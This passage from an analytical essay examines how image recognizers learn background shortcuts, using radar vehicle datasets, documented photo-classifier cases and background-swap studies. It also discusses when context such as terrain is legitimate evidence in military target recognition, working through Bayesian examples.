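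All 40 vehicles appear in the city, at the factory and on sandstone, but only 11 appear on bare soil and 11 in the woodland. *SAR-GTR* (2025), which describes a recognizer for this dataset, lists 14 types for those two scenes, but its counts for sandstone and bare soil add up to 21,888 chips, more than the official training set contains. Shaya's counts, with 11 types on bare soil, add up to exactly 19,584.

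A network trained on these two scenes could learn that bare soil means one of 11 vehicles. The totals suggest that each type has 384 chips per scene, so the 11 types on both kinds of ground have 768 training chips each and the other 29 have 384. A network that could only tell soil from sandstone, and always named one particular vehicle for each, would get 384 chips right on each, or 768 out of 19,584 (3.9%). It could do equally well by ignoring the ground and always naming one of the 11 more common types. So the type of ground explains almost none of the 75.6% that Shaya measured from the background alone. The rest must come from finer differences, such as the exact spot where each vehicle stood.

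Soil could still help when combined with the vehicle's appearance. If a blurred outline fits eight types and only two of them ever stood on bare soil, the soil narrows the candidates to those two. Relying on soil this way would cause errors in a new place. A network that treated city asphalt as more like bare soil than like sandstone would favor the 11 types seen on bare soil, although most vehicles in the city are other types.

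Shaya does not report which vehicles the network named when it was wrong in the new scenes, so the published figures cannot settle whether this happened. The mask-position control offers one hint. It scored 9.0% in the woodland and 4.1% at the factory, while a network that guessed only among the 11 common types would score 9.1% in the woodland, if the same 11 were there, and 2.5% at the factory.

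### SARATR-X

SARATR-X is a foundation model, a network trained in a general way, usually without labels, and then adapted to many tasks. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) built it by taking a network already trained on photographs and training it further on 186,600 images from 14 public radar collections of vehicles, ships, aircraft and other targets.

The training method is masked image modeling, in which the program hides parts of an image and the network predicts something about them from what remains visible. Usually the network predicts the brightness of each pixel, but radar images have a grainy pattern called speckle, which multiplies the brightness of each point by a random amount. SARATR-X therefore predicts the strength of edges. For each point, the program averages the brightness on opposite sides and takes the logarithm of the ratio. If one side averages 60 and the other 30, the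 ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm is about 0.69. Doubling the brightness of both sides leaves this value unchanged, but would double the output of Philco's Laplacian filter. The program does this calculation horizontally and vertically, at three sizes.

Shaya adapted SARATR-X to the same two tests.

| Test and input | SARATR-X | ConvNeXt-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed test, whole chip | 91.3% | 90.8% |
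| Mixed test, background only | 67.5% | 63.3% |
| New scenes, whole chip | 16.8% | 22.8% |
| New scenes, vehicle only | 26.1% | 30.8% |
| New scenes, background only | 6.0% | 6.9% |

Shaya concludes that SARATR-X "leans on the background more" than ConvNeXt does. He suggests, but has not tested, that masked image modeling made it good at representing terrain. This is plausible, because a network that has to fill in a hidden patch of grass must learn what grass looks like, and the training gives no extra weight to the vehicle. Li and colleagues knew about the background bias in MSTAR and added other collections to make the scenes more varied, but they also wanted the network to learn about the context of targets.

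Shaya has shown from background-only scores that SARATR-X can get more information than ConvNeXt from the ground when it has nothing else, but hardly that it relies on the ground more when the vehicle is visible. The two networks score almost the same on whole chips from the mixed test, which does not settle the question. The scene change is a better guide. Removing the surroundings raised the score of SARATR-X by 9.3 points and that of ConvNeXt by 8.0. The difference of 1.3 points is small enough to be chance, since repeated runs of one network varied by nearly a point. A background swap on both trained networks would test directly whether SARATR-X relies on the ground more.

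The 14 collections include MSTAR, so SARATR-X had probably already trained on its grass, though without labels. This may also explain part of the six-point gap on MSTAR's frame of grass, but not the 4-point gap on ATRNet-STAR, which is not among the 14. The two networks also differ in design, and Shaya enlarged the chips for SARATR-X but not for ConvNeXt. A fairer comparison would use HiViT, the design on which SARATR-X is built, without the radar training. Liu and colleagues tested HiViT on whole chips and got 15.8% in new scenes, against 19.5% for SARATR-X. The radar training therefore helped slightly with the change of scene in their tests, but they did not run background-only tests.

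### Other scores on the scene change

Liu and colleagues tested ten networks on the scene change, and the scores ranged from 12.9% to 33.6%. The best was HDANet, which their laboratory had designed to separate vehicles from clutter. It also learns to outline the vehicle. Two networks that use the full radar signal, including its phase, scored 26.1% and 29.7%, better than most of those that use only brightness.

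The recognizer in *SAR-GTR* represents each chip as at most 40 strong reflecting points instead of pixels, with seven measurements for each point, and classifies the pattern they form. It scored 31.2%, about the same as Shaya's vehicle-only network. Its input leaves out most of the ground texture, though some of the points may belong to walls or trees.

In *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, Inkawhich (2025) reports an independent test at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in which SARATR-X scored 21.6%. Inkawhich also took DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled web photographs, and continued its training on about 110,000 unlabeled radar images. This version scored 27.1%. When the unlabeled images also included the training chips from ATRNet-STAR's mixed test, the score rose to 47.6%.

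Those added chips came from all five scenes. The mixed training set is a random 70% of the collection, so it should contain about 70% of the scene-change test chips, or roughly 54,000 of the 77,791. Inkawhich discusses this in an appendix and defends it as a different kind of test, in which the recognizer may train on unlabeled images of a place before identifying the vehicles there. That can happen in practice if an aircraft visits a site repeatedly. But 47.6% does not measure how well the network would do on images from an aircraft's first visit to a new place.

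In *XuanJian-DINOSAR* (November 2026), Wu, Huang and colleagues reported 48.3%, with 35.0% in the woodland, and called the change of scene the largest remaining source of error. They too started from DINOv2 and trained it on radar images. They write that they excluded test images and near-duplicates from this training. However, they list 68,091 chips from ATRNet-STAR, which is the entire mixed training set, so they cannot have removed the chips that also belong to the scene-change test.

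| Recognizer | Tested by | Score in new scenes | Trained on unlabeled chips from those scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Liu and colleagues | 16.5% | No |
| SARATR-X | Shaya | 16.8% | No |
| SARATR-X | Liu and colleagues | 19.5% | No |
| SARATR-X | Inkawhich | 21.6% | No |
| ConvNeXt-Small, whole chip | Shaya | 22.8% | No |
| DINOv2 with radar training | Inkawhich | 27.1% | No |
| ConvNeXt-Small, vehicle only | Shaya | 30.8% | No |
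| Reflecting points | *SAR-GTR* | 31.2% | No |
| HDANet | Liu and colleagues | 33.6% | No |
| DINOv2 with more radar training | Inkawhich | 47.6% | Yes |
| XuanJian-DINOSAR | Wu and colleagues | 48.3% | Yes |

The three scores for SARATR-X differ by almost 5 points, so the details of training matter nearly as much as the choice between some of these networks. Of the four best networks that did not train on the test scenes, three use a representation or a training method that separates the vehicle from its surroundings. The fourth, DINOv2, was pretrained on a much broader set of images. None of the four gets more than about a third of the vehicles right.

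Shaya has also announced a study of ships in Sentinel-1 satellite radar images, with labels from AIS, the radio system ships use to broadcast their identity and position. He says that location and ship size explain much of what the networks learn, but he has not yet published the figures.

### A shortcut that is not in the background

Shaya's last experiment produced a similar failure involving the radar's viewing angle. Military recognizers usually depend on a library of reference images, which often lacks some vehicles at some angles. To imitate this, he trained networks on images from two depression angles but left out 10 of the 40 vehicles at one angle. He then tested the networks at that angle, and repeated the experiment until every vehicle had been left out.

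For comparison, he trained other networks without images of any of the 40 vehicles at the test angle. In both experiments, each of the 10 missing vehicles had 230 training images at the other angle. Only the images of the other 30 vehicles changed.

| Training angle of the missing vehicles | Test angle | Score when all 40 lack the test angle | Score of the 10 missing when the other 30 have it | Share of wrong answers that name one of the 30 |
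|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 84% |
| 15° | 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 96% |
| 15° | 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 98% |

The last column follows from Shaya's figures. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the other 39 vehicles, about 77% of them would be one of the 30 with images at the test angle. At the larger gaps, almost all of them are.

According to Shaya, the angle itself becomes a clue. The length of the shadow and the pattern of bright points change with the depression angle, so a network can tell a 60° chip from a 15° one. In training, every 60° chip showed one of the 30 vehicles. The network could therefore reduce its errors by never naming the other 10 at that angle, but this rule failed when one of them appeared at 60°. Bare soil could mislead a network in the same way, since 29 of the 40 vehicles have no training images there.

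The networks still scored 69% to 86% on the 30 vehicles at the test angle, so a user might trust them there. Shaya calls the errors confident misidentifications, but he reports only which vehicle the network named, not the probability it gave that answer. The errors could be serious even without high confidence. An army is likely to have more complete images of its own vehicles than of an enemy's, so a network could label an enemy vehicle seen from an unusual angle as a friendly one.

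He proposes that the operators, who know the radar's depression angle, check how far it is from that of the nearest library image of each candidate vehicle and send the chip to a human analyst when the gap is large. This needs no change to the network. A similar check for the ground would be harder, because there is no equally simple measure of how much a new site differs from the ones in the library.

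## Background cues in photographs

Among ordinary photographs, the documented case closest to the tank story is Thomas Dietterich's insect classifier, which relied on bubbles in the alcohol because students had photographed one class at a time. Unlike the tank story, this case has a named witness, since Dietterich ran the project himself and found the mistake embarrassing. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes his account, which gives no date or accuracy figures. The account is good evidence that the fault occurred, but it doesn't show how much accuracy would have fallen without the bubbles.

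### Photographing in random order

Dietterich's remedy was to photograph the specimens in random order. Suppose students photograph 60 specimens from each of 54 classes, at 120 specimens a day for 27 days. If they work box by box, they photograph only two classes each day. A classifier that can recognize the day from its bubbles can then get about half the photographs right by choosing between those two classes, compared with 1.9% by guessing among all 54. If the students draw the vials in random order, each day includes about two specimens of every class, and recognizing the day is almost useless. Some classes will by chance be a little more common on some days, but these chance differences do not carry over to held-out specimens.

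Photographing specimens in random order also removes cues that nobody has thought of, such as a lamp that dims over the month or a student who focuses the camera differently. Precautions taken after the photography are weaker. Engineers often put all the photographs of one specimen in either the training set or the test set, so that a classifier cannot pass by memorizing individual insects. This would not have exposed the bubbles, because other specimens from the same box shared them. Holding out a whole day's photographs would not have worked either, since each class was photographed on only one day. The students would have had to photograph some specimens again on another day.

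Drawing vials at random takes longer than emptying one box at a time, and a student may put a vial back in the wrong box. An easier compromise is to photograph a few specimens from every box in each session. Military collectors have less freedom because they cannot decide where another country parks its tanks. The cost kept even the ATRNet-STAR team, which controlled all 40 of its vehicles, from moving them often.

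### Wolves, huskies and snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built a flawed classifier that relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies. They wanted to find out whether people would notice. People often retell the story as if the flaw were accidental.

They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a simple linear classifier on the output of an early layer of Inception, a network Google had trained on everyday photographs. On 60 more photographs, the classifier labeled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow, or light ground at the bottom of the picture, regardless of what the animal looked like.

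Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten photographs, with the classifier's answers, to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight answers were right. In the other two, the classifier labeled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then showed the same photographs with explanations from LIME, their diagnostic method, and repeated the questions. LIME grays out random combinations of patches in an image and estimates how much each patch contributed to the answer.

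| Students who | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This result is about people's judgment, so it doesn't show how often networks learn to rely on snow by accident. The conditions also made the fault fairly easy to find. Two of the ten photographs were counterexamples, and nearly half the students had thought of snow before they saw any explanation. No comparison group answered the questions twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the improvement.

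Like an occlusion map, LIME can miss a cue spread over the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that it cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tint does not come from any single patch.

The same paper describes a shortcut that arose by accident, although in text rather than photographs. A classifier sorted newsgroup messages into those about atheism and those about Christianity, and got 94% of held-out messages right. It relied partly on words in the message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, nearly all of them about atheism. It scored only 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects, where guessing would score 50%. Ribeiro and colleagues then removed many of the misleading words and trained it again. Its held-out score fell to 88.6% but its score on the web pages rose to 69.0%, so choosing between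 the two versions by held-out score would have meant picking the worse one. They add that many researchers had unknowingly published classifiers with this fault.

### Horses, boats and airplanes

PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object, was for years a standard test of recognizers. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two recognizers on it in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes small edge patterns in eight overlapping regions of the picture and weights each region's patterns separately. The other was a neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs.

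The scores below are average precision, which is high when a recognizer ranks the photographs that contain an object above those that don't.

| Class | Fisher vector score | Network score | What the Fisher vector classifier used | What the network used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% | Copyright tag, hurdles, sometimes the horse and rider | Horse and rider |
| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% | Water | Outline of the boat |
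| Airplane | 79.1% | 88.1% | Sky as well as the airplane | Mostly the airplane, partly the image's border |

The two recognizers scored almost the same on horses, although they worked very differently. About a fifth of the horse photographs came from one horse-themed website and carried its copyright tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag from such a photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a photograph of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

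The Fisher vector classifier identified boats by the water at the bottom of the picture. It treated hulls and masts below the horizon as evidence against a boat because they hid the water. It labeled a shipwreck on land an airplane.

The Fisher vector classifier relied heavily on sky to identify airplanes, though it had also learned to recognize the airplanes themselves. The network treated smooth blue strips along the edges of an image as a sign of an airplane, although the common summary is that it recognized airplanes by the sky. It accepted only square images, so its engineers had shrunk each photograph to fit and filled the empty space by repeating the pixels at the edge. This added smooth blue strips, usually at the top and bottom, to photographs of airplanes in clear skies.

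Lapuschkin and colleagues checked this by changing the strips. Every replacement they tried lowered the network's airplane score on photographs of airplanes. Random noise lowered it most, and plain sky blue lowered it less than a random color did. Adding sky-blue strips to photographs without airplanes raised the airplane score. The score rose more for wide photographs, which have strips above and below, where sky would be, than for tall ones, which have strips at the sides.

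They concluded that the network used the strips "in part" but did not mainly depend on them. They warned that it might report airplanes whenever a camera pointed at empty sky, but did not test this. They had missed the problem when they looked through saliency maps for all 20 classes, and found it only when a program grouped similar maps and a small cluster stood out.

Lapuschkin and colleagues give two main reasons for the difference between the recognizers. The Fisher vector classifier treats each region of the picture separately, which makes rules such as "water at the bottom" easy to learn, and it was trained on a small collection with little variety. The network had already learned from ImageNet pictures of horses, boats and airplanes in many settings. This supports Branwen's argument that starting from a well-trained network protects against shortcuts, but the blue strips show that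 the protection is incomplete.

### Animals at new sites

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. Each camera photographs the same patch of ground for months, and no photographer chooses the scene. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 of these pictures, showing 15 kinds of animal at 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures from ten of the sites and tested it on other pictures from those sites and on pictures from nine others.

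| Input | Errors at familiar sites | Errors at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Each site had its own mix of species, so the network could have used the site as a clue, such as by learning that a certain rock usually appears with a certain animal. Beery and colleagues trained on pictures from even days and tested on pictures from odd days, so every rock in the familiar-site test also appeared in training. They chose this split because dividing the pictures at a single date introduced changes in vegetation and season that would have confounded the comparison.

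Cropping cut the gap in error rate between familiar and new sites from 22 percentage points to 11, as one would expect if the network had been using the background. But cropping also makes a small animal fill more of the network's input, which probably explains why errors fell at the familiar sites too. The relative gap grew, from 2.2 times as many errors at new sites to 2.4 times.

Much of the drop in performance that remains after cropping may have nothing to do with a learned link between place and species. Some cameras used infrared light and others a white flash, and animals walked past at different distances and angles. The crops also still contain some ground. Beery and colleagues showed that the network did much worse in new places, but measuring how much of that drop came from a background shortcut would require testing the network on backgrounds alone or swapping the backgrounds.

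Their best-known illustration is weaker evidence because it consists of three pictures they chose to make a point. A commercial recognition service labeled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but did not list "cow" among its top five labels for either of two pictures of cows on a beach.

*WildIng* (2026) pairs the camera-trap pictures with pictures from the Serengeti to test how well a model designed to cope with a change of region recognizes wildlife across continents.

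### Swapped backgrounds, from 2020 to 2026

Xiao and colleagues ran a controlled test by pasting objects onto backgrounds from the same class and from random classes. They tested ready-made networks that had been trained on all of ImageNet. Of these, the standard network lost the least accuracy, 6 points, and others lost up to 14. The networks that Xiao and colleagues trained themselves, on only the test's nine broad classes, lost between 13 and 22 points.

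They also trained networks on photographs from which they had removed the objects. These networks got 40% to 50% of the pictures right, compared with 11% for guessing. Networks trained on whole ImageNet photographs did much worse on pictures without objects, mostly between 12% and 21%. The backgrounds therefore contained far more information about the objects than those networks used.

*Noise or Signal: The Role of Image Backgrounds in Object Recognition* reports that 87.5% of objects could be paired with a background that made the network name the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, found by trying many backgrounds for each object, so it matters more for decoys than for ordinary use. The paper also estimates that networks trained on its nine classes needed the background to classify about 35% of the pictures. Mistakes caused by pasting objects onto new backgrounds raised this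 estimate, because it counted every picture that a network got right in the original and wrong with a random background.

As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on objects with random backgrounds. It scored only 15% on backgrounds alone, and 17 points higher than an ordinarily trained network on test images with random backgrounds. But it did worse on the original photographs, where the background is usually a helpful clue.

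Their pictures are still in use. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of how classifiers use visual cues, matches two versions of each object so that its pixels, size and position stay the same and only the background changes. A newer set of images, ImageNet-OOC1k, allows finer measurements. For *How Far Is Too Far?*, researchers at Goethe University Frankfurt removed the objects from 1,137 scenes, used software to fill the holes, and pasted in other objects, from ones much like the original to ones with nothing in common with it.

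To rank the objects by similarity, the researchers compared the weights that ten trained classifiers had learned for each class. They treated each class's weights as a vector and defined the distance between two classes as one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The researchers rescaled the distances and averaged them over the ten classifiers.

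All 35 networks tested did worse as the backgrounds matched the objects less well, with accuracy 9 to 19 points lower on the worst-matched backgrounds than on the best-matched ones. With no object in the picture, six representative networks still identified the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among the 1,000 classes. Their wrong answers were often similar to the missing object.

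The decline came mainly from natural settings. For some backgrounds, more often ones with human surroundings, accuracy rose as the mismatch grew. The Frankfurt researchers suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations. The result also depends on the measure of similarity. Ranking the classes by their place in WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of words, gave a different curve.

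The researchers examined one network's mistakes more closely. In some of them, the background had led the network to the wrong final answer even though many small patches of the image still pointed to the right object. A correction based on the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images used to develop it.

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025), a study of 18 versions of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, argues against using accuracy alone to measure reliance on the background. After a background change, a network may confuse two similar breeds of dog, which is a different fault from answering "insect" because the dog is on a leaf. High accuracy doesn't prove that a network relies on the object either. The objection applies less to the study by Xiao and colleagues, whose nine classes were as different as dogs and vehicles, than to the Frankfurt study, which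 had many similar classes. Even in the Frankfurt study, though, the right answer dropped out of the networks' top five guesses more often as the mismatch grew.

### Vision-language models

The Frankfurt study appeared in November 2026, but many of its networks are older, including ResNet-50 (2015) and CLIP (2021). Most people now use large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of these models on questions about real photographs that contain misleading correlations. Even the best models of the time frequently relied on the correlations. Correcting the fault lowered the models' overall performance.

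*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces the problem to collections such as MSCOCO, in which objects usually appear in their typical surroundings. It warns that a model may keep relying on the background when the object is absent or hard to see. A tank detector with this flaw would raise false alarms on an empty training range.

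These studies are good evidence that training on far more pictures did not rid vision-language models of the problem. They are weaker evidence of how large the problem was at the end of 2026, because the SpuriVerse figures are a year and a half old and the models have improved a great deal since then.

### Military photographs and infrared images

None of these experiments used military targets, and there is little evidence from photographs or infrared images of vehicles, warplanes and warships. Murray's 1961 test with an aircraft and a protective bank used hand-made silhouettes. Rapp's 1970 study compared one tank with one grove of trees. The Reddit user's account of a missile seeker that had learned to recognize trees is the most direct report, but no document supports it. Armies may have run better tests and kept the results secret.

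The radar results cannot establish how much a photograph recognizer depends on the ground. A photograph shows color and shape that a radar image lacks, so the recognizer should depend on the ground less than a network trained on MSTAR does, but the size of the difference has to be measured.

Infrared collections filmed at a few sites have an extra difficulty because the ground changes temperature during the day. Suppose a crew films tanks at dawn, when the ground is at 10°C, and trucks in the afternoon, when it is at 25°C. If the engine covers of both are at 40°C, the tanks' covers are 30 degrees warmer than the ground and the trucks' are 15 degrees warmer. If the camera adjusts its brightness scale to each scene, as many do, this difference also affects the pixels on the vehicle. A recognizer could then use the time of day even after an engineer cut away the background. To test for this,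 engineers would need to hold out whole sites and times of day, with every vehicle present at each. They would also need records of place and time, which Milgram and Rosenfeld could not get in the 1970s because of secrecy.

In overhead images, the airfield is the likely clue to an aircraft's type. Air forces keep some types at only a few bases, so a collection might show every example of one bomber on the same two aprons. A random split would then put images of both aprons in both the training and test sets. Engineers could paste the bombers into images of other airfields, or collect pictures of them visiting other bases.

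The closest evidence for ships comes from the Fisher vector classifier that relied on water instead of boats. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggested that a classifier trained on ships afloat might reject one in dry dock. A warship recognizer trained mostly on ships under way could miss the same ships beside a pier, among cranes and warehouses. This is simple to test if the collection includes photographs of the same ships at sea and in port. If it shows the navy's own ships in port and a rival's at sea, the recognizer can score well by telling port from sea.

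### Failures with other causes

When a recognizer performs worse in the field, the cause can't be identified from its score alone. For example, one trained on missile launchers photographed at a slant from a distant aircraft might fail on pictures taken from directly overhead. The cause could be the different ground or the change in how the launchers look, since their sides are no longer visible. Shaya's radar networks also performed worse when the viewing angle changed.

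A background swap can distinguish between the two causes. The engineers cut out launchers photographed at the original angle and paste them onto unfamiliar ground seen from the same angle. If the recognizer still finds them, the ground is probably not the cause, and the remedy is to add overhead pictures of launchers, since more varied ground would help very little.

Without such a test, even a likely explanation remains a guess. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* describes a competition on the data-science site Kaggle to classify fish from photographs taken on fishing boats. One competitor's network solved the task almost at once, then failed on the photographs the organizers used for checking. The boat was a good predictor of the fish, so the network may well have learned to recognize the boats. But the essay's short account does not mention anyone checking this by moving the fish to a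 different boat. The Reddit user's story is less reliable, but it does include such a test.

The essay also lists the dogs that the Soviet army trained in the Second World War to attack German tanks. One reason the program failed was that the trainers had used Soviet tanks, which ran on different fuel. The dogs recognized the smell of the fuel or its containers, so they sought out Soviet tanks instead of German ones. A background swap would not have caught this, because the smell came from the tank itself.

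## When surroundings are legitimate evidence

The Perceptron file that the CIA released in 2005 contains a plan for using surroundings on purpose. *Design of a photo interpretation automaton* (Holmes, Leland and Richmond, 1962) proposed a machine that would interpret aerial photographs in two stages. First it would name simple objects, such as aircraft, buildings and runways, from their silhouettes. Then it would combine those names with the objects' positions, giving each a suitable weight. For example, it would identify aircraft near a runway and a group of buildings as an airfield.

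None of these parts is enough alone to identify an airfield. A long straight strip could be a road, and an aircraft could have made a forced landing in a field. Finding all three close together is much stronger evidence of an airfield. The engineers planned to recognize the terrain around an object by its texture, but had not yet used the terrain to help identify the object.

Human photo interpreters reason in much the same way. Azriel Rosenfeld, who later worked on the infrared tank finder of the 1970s, examined their methods in *An Approach to Automatic Photographic Interpretation* (1962). He wrote that recognizing most kinds of target requires finding particular shapes and textures in particular positions relative to one another. For example, water shows almost no detail from the air unless the sun glitters on it, so a smooth area helps identify a ship, a bridge or a harbor.

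*Imagery Exploitation System/Balanced Technology Initiative* (Esch, 1992) lists the steps that US Army image analysts follow. They review the terrain and earlier pictures, find vehicles, and group them into companies and battalions. They then use the terrain, intelligence reports and the military situation as evidence for or against each vehicle and unit. Finally, they compare the layout with the enemy's doctrine and predict where any missing units should be. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, Harvey, Ruggiero and colleagues likewise described analysts using their knowledge of the world to find facilities in satellite images.

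### Multiplying the odds

Bayes' theorem turns this reasoning into arithmetic:

odds of a target = prior odds × target evidence × context evidence

The prior odds are the odds of a target before anyone looks at the particular spot. Each kind of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it appears at spots with a target than at spots without one. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

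Suppose that in some stretch of country, 1 spot holds a tank for every 20 that don't. At one spot, the recognizer detects a blurry shape that is four times as common where there is a tank as where there isn't. Fresh tracks also lead to the spot. In the training images, tracks led to 50% of the tanks and 10% of the empty spots, so they were five times as common where there was a tank. The odds of a tank at this spot are 1/20 × 4 × 5 = 1, a probability of 50%.

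The army then moves the recognizer to farmland. Tractors have left tracks at 80% of the empty spots there, and tank crews often brush out their own, so only 40% of the tanks have them. Seeing tracks should now multiply the odds of a tank by 0.5, which makes the correct odds 1/20 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.1, or a probability of about 9%. The recognizer still multiplies by 5 and outputs 50%.

| Calculation | Prior odds | Target evidence | Context evidence | Probability |
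|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 1 to 20 | 4 | 1 | 17% |
| Shape and tracks, original site | 1 to 20 | 4 | 5 | 50% |
| Shape and tracks, farmland, correct | 1 to 20 | 4 | 0.5 | 9% |
| Shape and tracks, farmland, as reported | 1 to 20 | 4 | 5 | 50% |

Of 100 spots like this on the farmland, a user would expect about 50 to have tanks but find only about 9. A recognizer that ignored tracks would put the chance of a tank at 17%, much closer to the true figure of about 9%. At the original site, however, it would also give 17%, when the correct figure is 50%.

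The multiplication is correct only if the two kinds of evidence are independent once we know whether a tank is there. Suppose the context is a hedge instead of tracks, and it also multiplies the odds by 5. Hedges cast dark, blurry shadows, so a blurry shape might be four times as common when a tank is present as when it is absent in open country, but only 1.5 times as common beside a hedge. The correct odds are then 1/20 × 1.5 × 5 = 0.375, or a 27% probability instead of 50%.

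Counting a clue twice also gives the wrong answer. If a network trained on whole images supplies the "target evidence", its figure may already include the tracks, making it 20 when the shape alone would justify 4. Multiplying by 5 again for the tracks then gives odds of 5 to 1, or 83%. The airfield machine could have made a similar mistake by using an aircraft to identify an airfield and then using the airfield to confirm the aircraft.

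### What separates fair evidence from a shortcut

Whether a background clue is legitimate evidence depends mostly on why it appears with the target. Ships are on water in almost any collection of images. If each MSTAR vehicle stood on its own patch of grass, the link between vehicle and patch exists only in the MSTAR images. Many useful clues fall between these two cases.

| Clue | Why it goes with the target | What would break the link |
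|---|---|---|
| Water around a ship | Ships float | A dry dock |
| Firm, fairly level ground under a tank | Tanks sink or tip over elsewhere | A hard frost, or a map that is out of date |
| A hedge beside a tank | Crews want cover | Country without hedges, or a crew that parks in the open |
| A certain airfield under a certain type of bomber | The air force's current basing plan | An order to move |
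| A certain patch of grass under a certain vehicle | The collectors parked it there | Any new site |

The table runs roughly from the most lasting link to the least. The middle rows are the hard cases because their links are real but depend on people's choices. A recognizer that uses the bomber's home airfield may be right for years, then suddenly fail when the bomber is moved to another base.

An Army program illustrates the difference between habit and physics. Esch's papers describe IES/BTI, a system for finding companies and battalions in radar images. Its engineers hoped to identify units by comparing the arrangement of vehicles with textbook formations. In a second paper with the same title, Esch (June 1992) reported that the comparison gave disappointing results in both regions where they tried it. In Europe, units that were moving, assembling or halted near a road did not keep to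 the classic formations. In South West Asia, all units looked much alike or had no pattern. The comparison did work for artillery, and Esch said this was because physics favors regular patterns for guns.

Even a lasting link can change in strength. Esch rated the value of reasoning about terrain as high in Europe and low in South West Asia, without giving a reason. One likely reason is that firm ground is a useful clue only where it is scarce. If tanks can stand on a fifth of the land and false alarms are spread evenly over all of it, a tank is five times as likely as a false alarm to be on firm ground. In a desert where tanks can stand on 90% of the land, it is only 1.1 times as likely. Tanks need firm ground in both places, but a recognizer that kept the European figure of 5 in the desert would again report 50% in the example above, when the correct figure is 18%.

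It also matters how easily an opponent could break the link between a target and its surroundings. A warship cannot operate on land, but a tank crew can park away from hedges or set up a dummy tank beside one.

The last test is whether the recognizer can report target evidence and context evidence separately. If it can, an officer who knows about the tractors could replace the 5 with 0.5. Separate figures also show how much an answer rests on the target and how much on its surroundings, which someone deciding whether to fire needs to know. With prior odds of 1 to 20, a report of 50% could come from target evidence of 20 and context evidence of 1, or from the reverse. In the reverse case, the recognizer has found a place where a tank would be likely, but nothing that looks like a tank.

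### Context in military recognizers, 1992 to 2020

IES/BTI came close to meeting these tests. Its engineers designed the first stage to detect more than 90% of the vehicles in a radar image, and accepted that more than half of its detections might be false. The system gave each detection a likelihood ratio based on the image, which according to Esch was at least 10 for 90% of military vehicles and at most 1 for half of the false alarms. It then discarded detections in "no-go" areas, grouped the rest into clusters, and gave each cluster a separate ratio for how well the ground suited a military unit.

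A Bayesian network combined these ratios by passing probabilities between linked hypotheses. The engineers attached each piece of evidence to a single level, such as company or battalion, so the network would not count it twice. They kept what they knew about each region and enemy in separate tables, which they could change without rewriting the program. Esch warned that a system whose evidence is expensive to recalibrate "may be left fighting the last war".

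The developers tuned the system on 18 images and tested it on 33 others that covered different ground. It found 45 of 74 battalions (61%) and missed 20 completely. Of the 87 battalions it reported, 11 (13%) contained no real vehicles. The whole system worked moderately well on new ground, but the test does not show how much the terrain helped, because Esch gave no score for the system without terrain.

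The no-go areas were the riskiest part of the design. Discarding a detection is the same as giving it context evidence of zero, which no amount of target evidence can offset. Esch reported that lining up images with maps had failed because mapmakers shift features slightly to keep a map readable. Such an error could make the system mistake a tank on a riverbank for one in the river and discard the detection.

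Ratches, Walters and colleagues (1997) reviewed ten years of the Army's own tests, covering more than 75 recognizers, in *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs*. They wrote that the early recognizers detected no more than 70% of targets even in low clutter, and did significantly worse in environmental conditions outside their training sets. They described using outside data, such as distance from a laser rangefinder, position and weather, to reject some candidate targets, and argued that large further gains would require independent information. Distance is a good example because it helps determine whether a tank-shaped spot is the size of a tank. It also comes from a different instrument, so it is less likely than the ground in the picture to duplicate information already in the image.

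Radar researchers were meanwhile using context in narrower ways. *Identification of Airfield Runways in Synthetic Aperture Radar Images* (Finch and Antonacopoulos, 1998) used it to help find runways. Military vehicles often stay close to hedges and the edges of woods for cover, and they often travel in groups. *Contextual information in SAR target detection* (Blacknell, 2001), from a British defense research agency, used both habits to raise or lower the prior odds of a target at each point of the image, which has the same effect as multiplying by context evidence. Using all the context improved performance by about 13%.

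Blacknell's 13% gain is one of the few measured gains from deliberately using context, but it was measured on simulated images. If the simulated vehicles kept to hedges as often as the method assumed, 13% is the gain when that assumption is right. With real crews in a different landscape, the gain might be smaller or become a loss.

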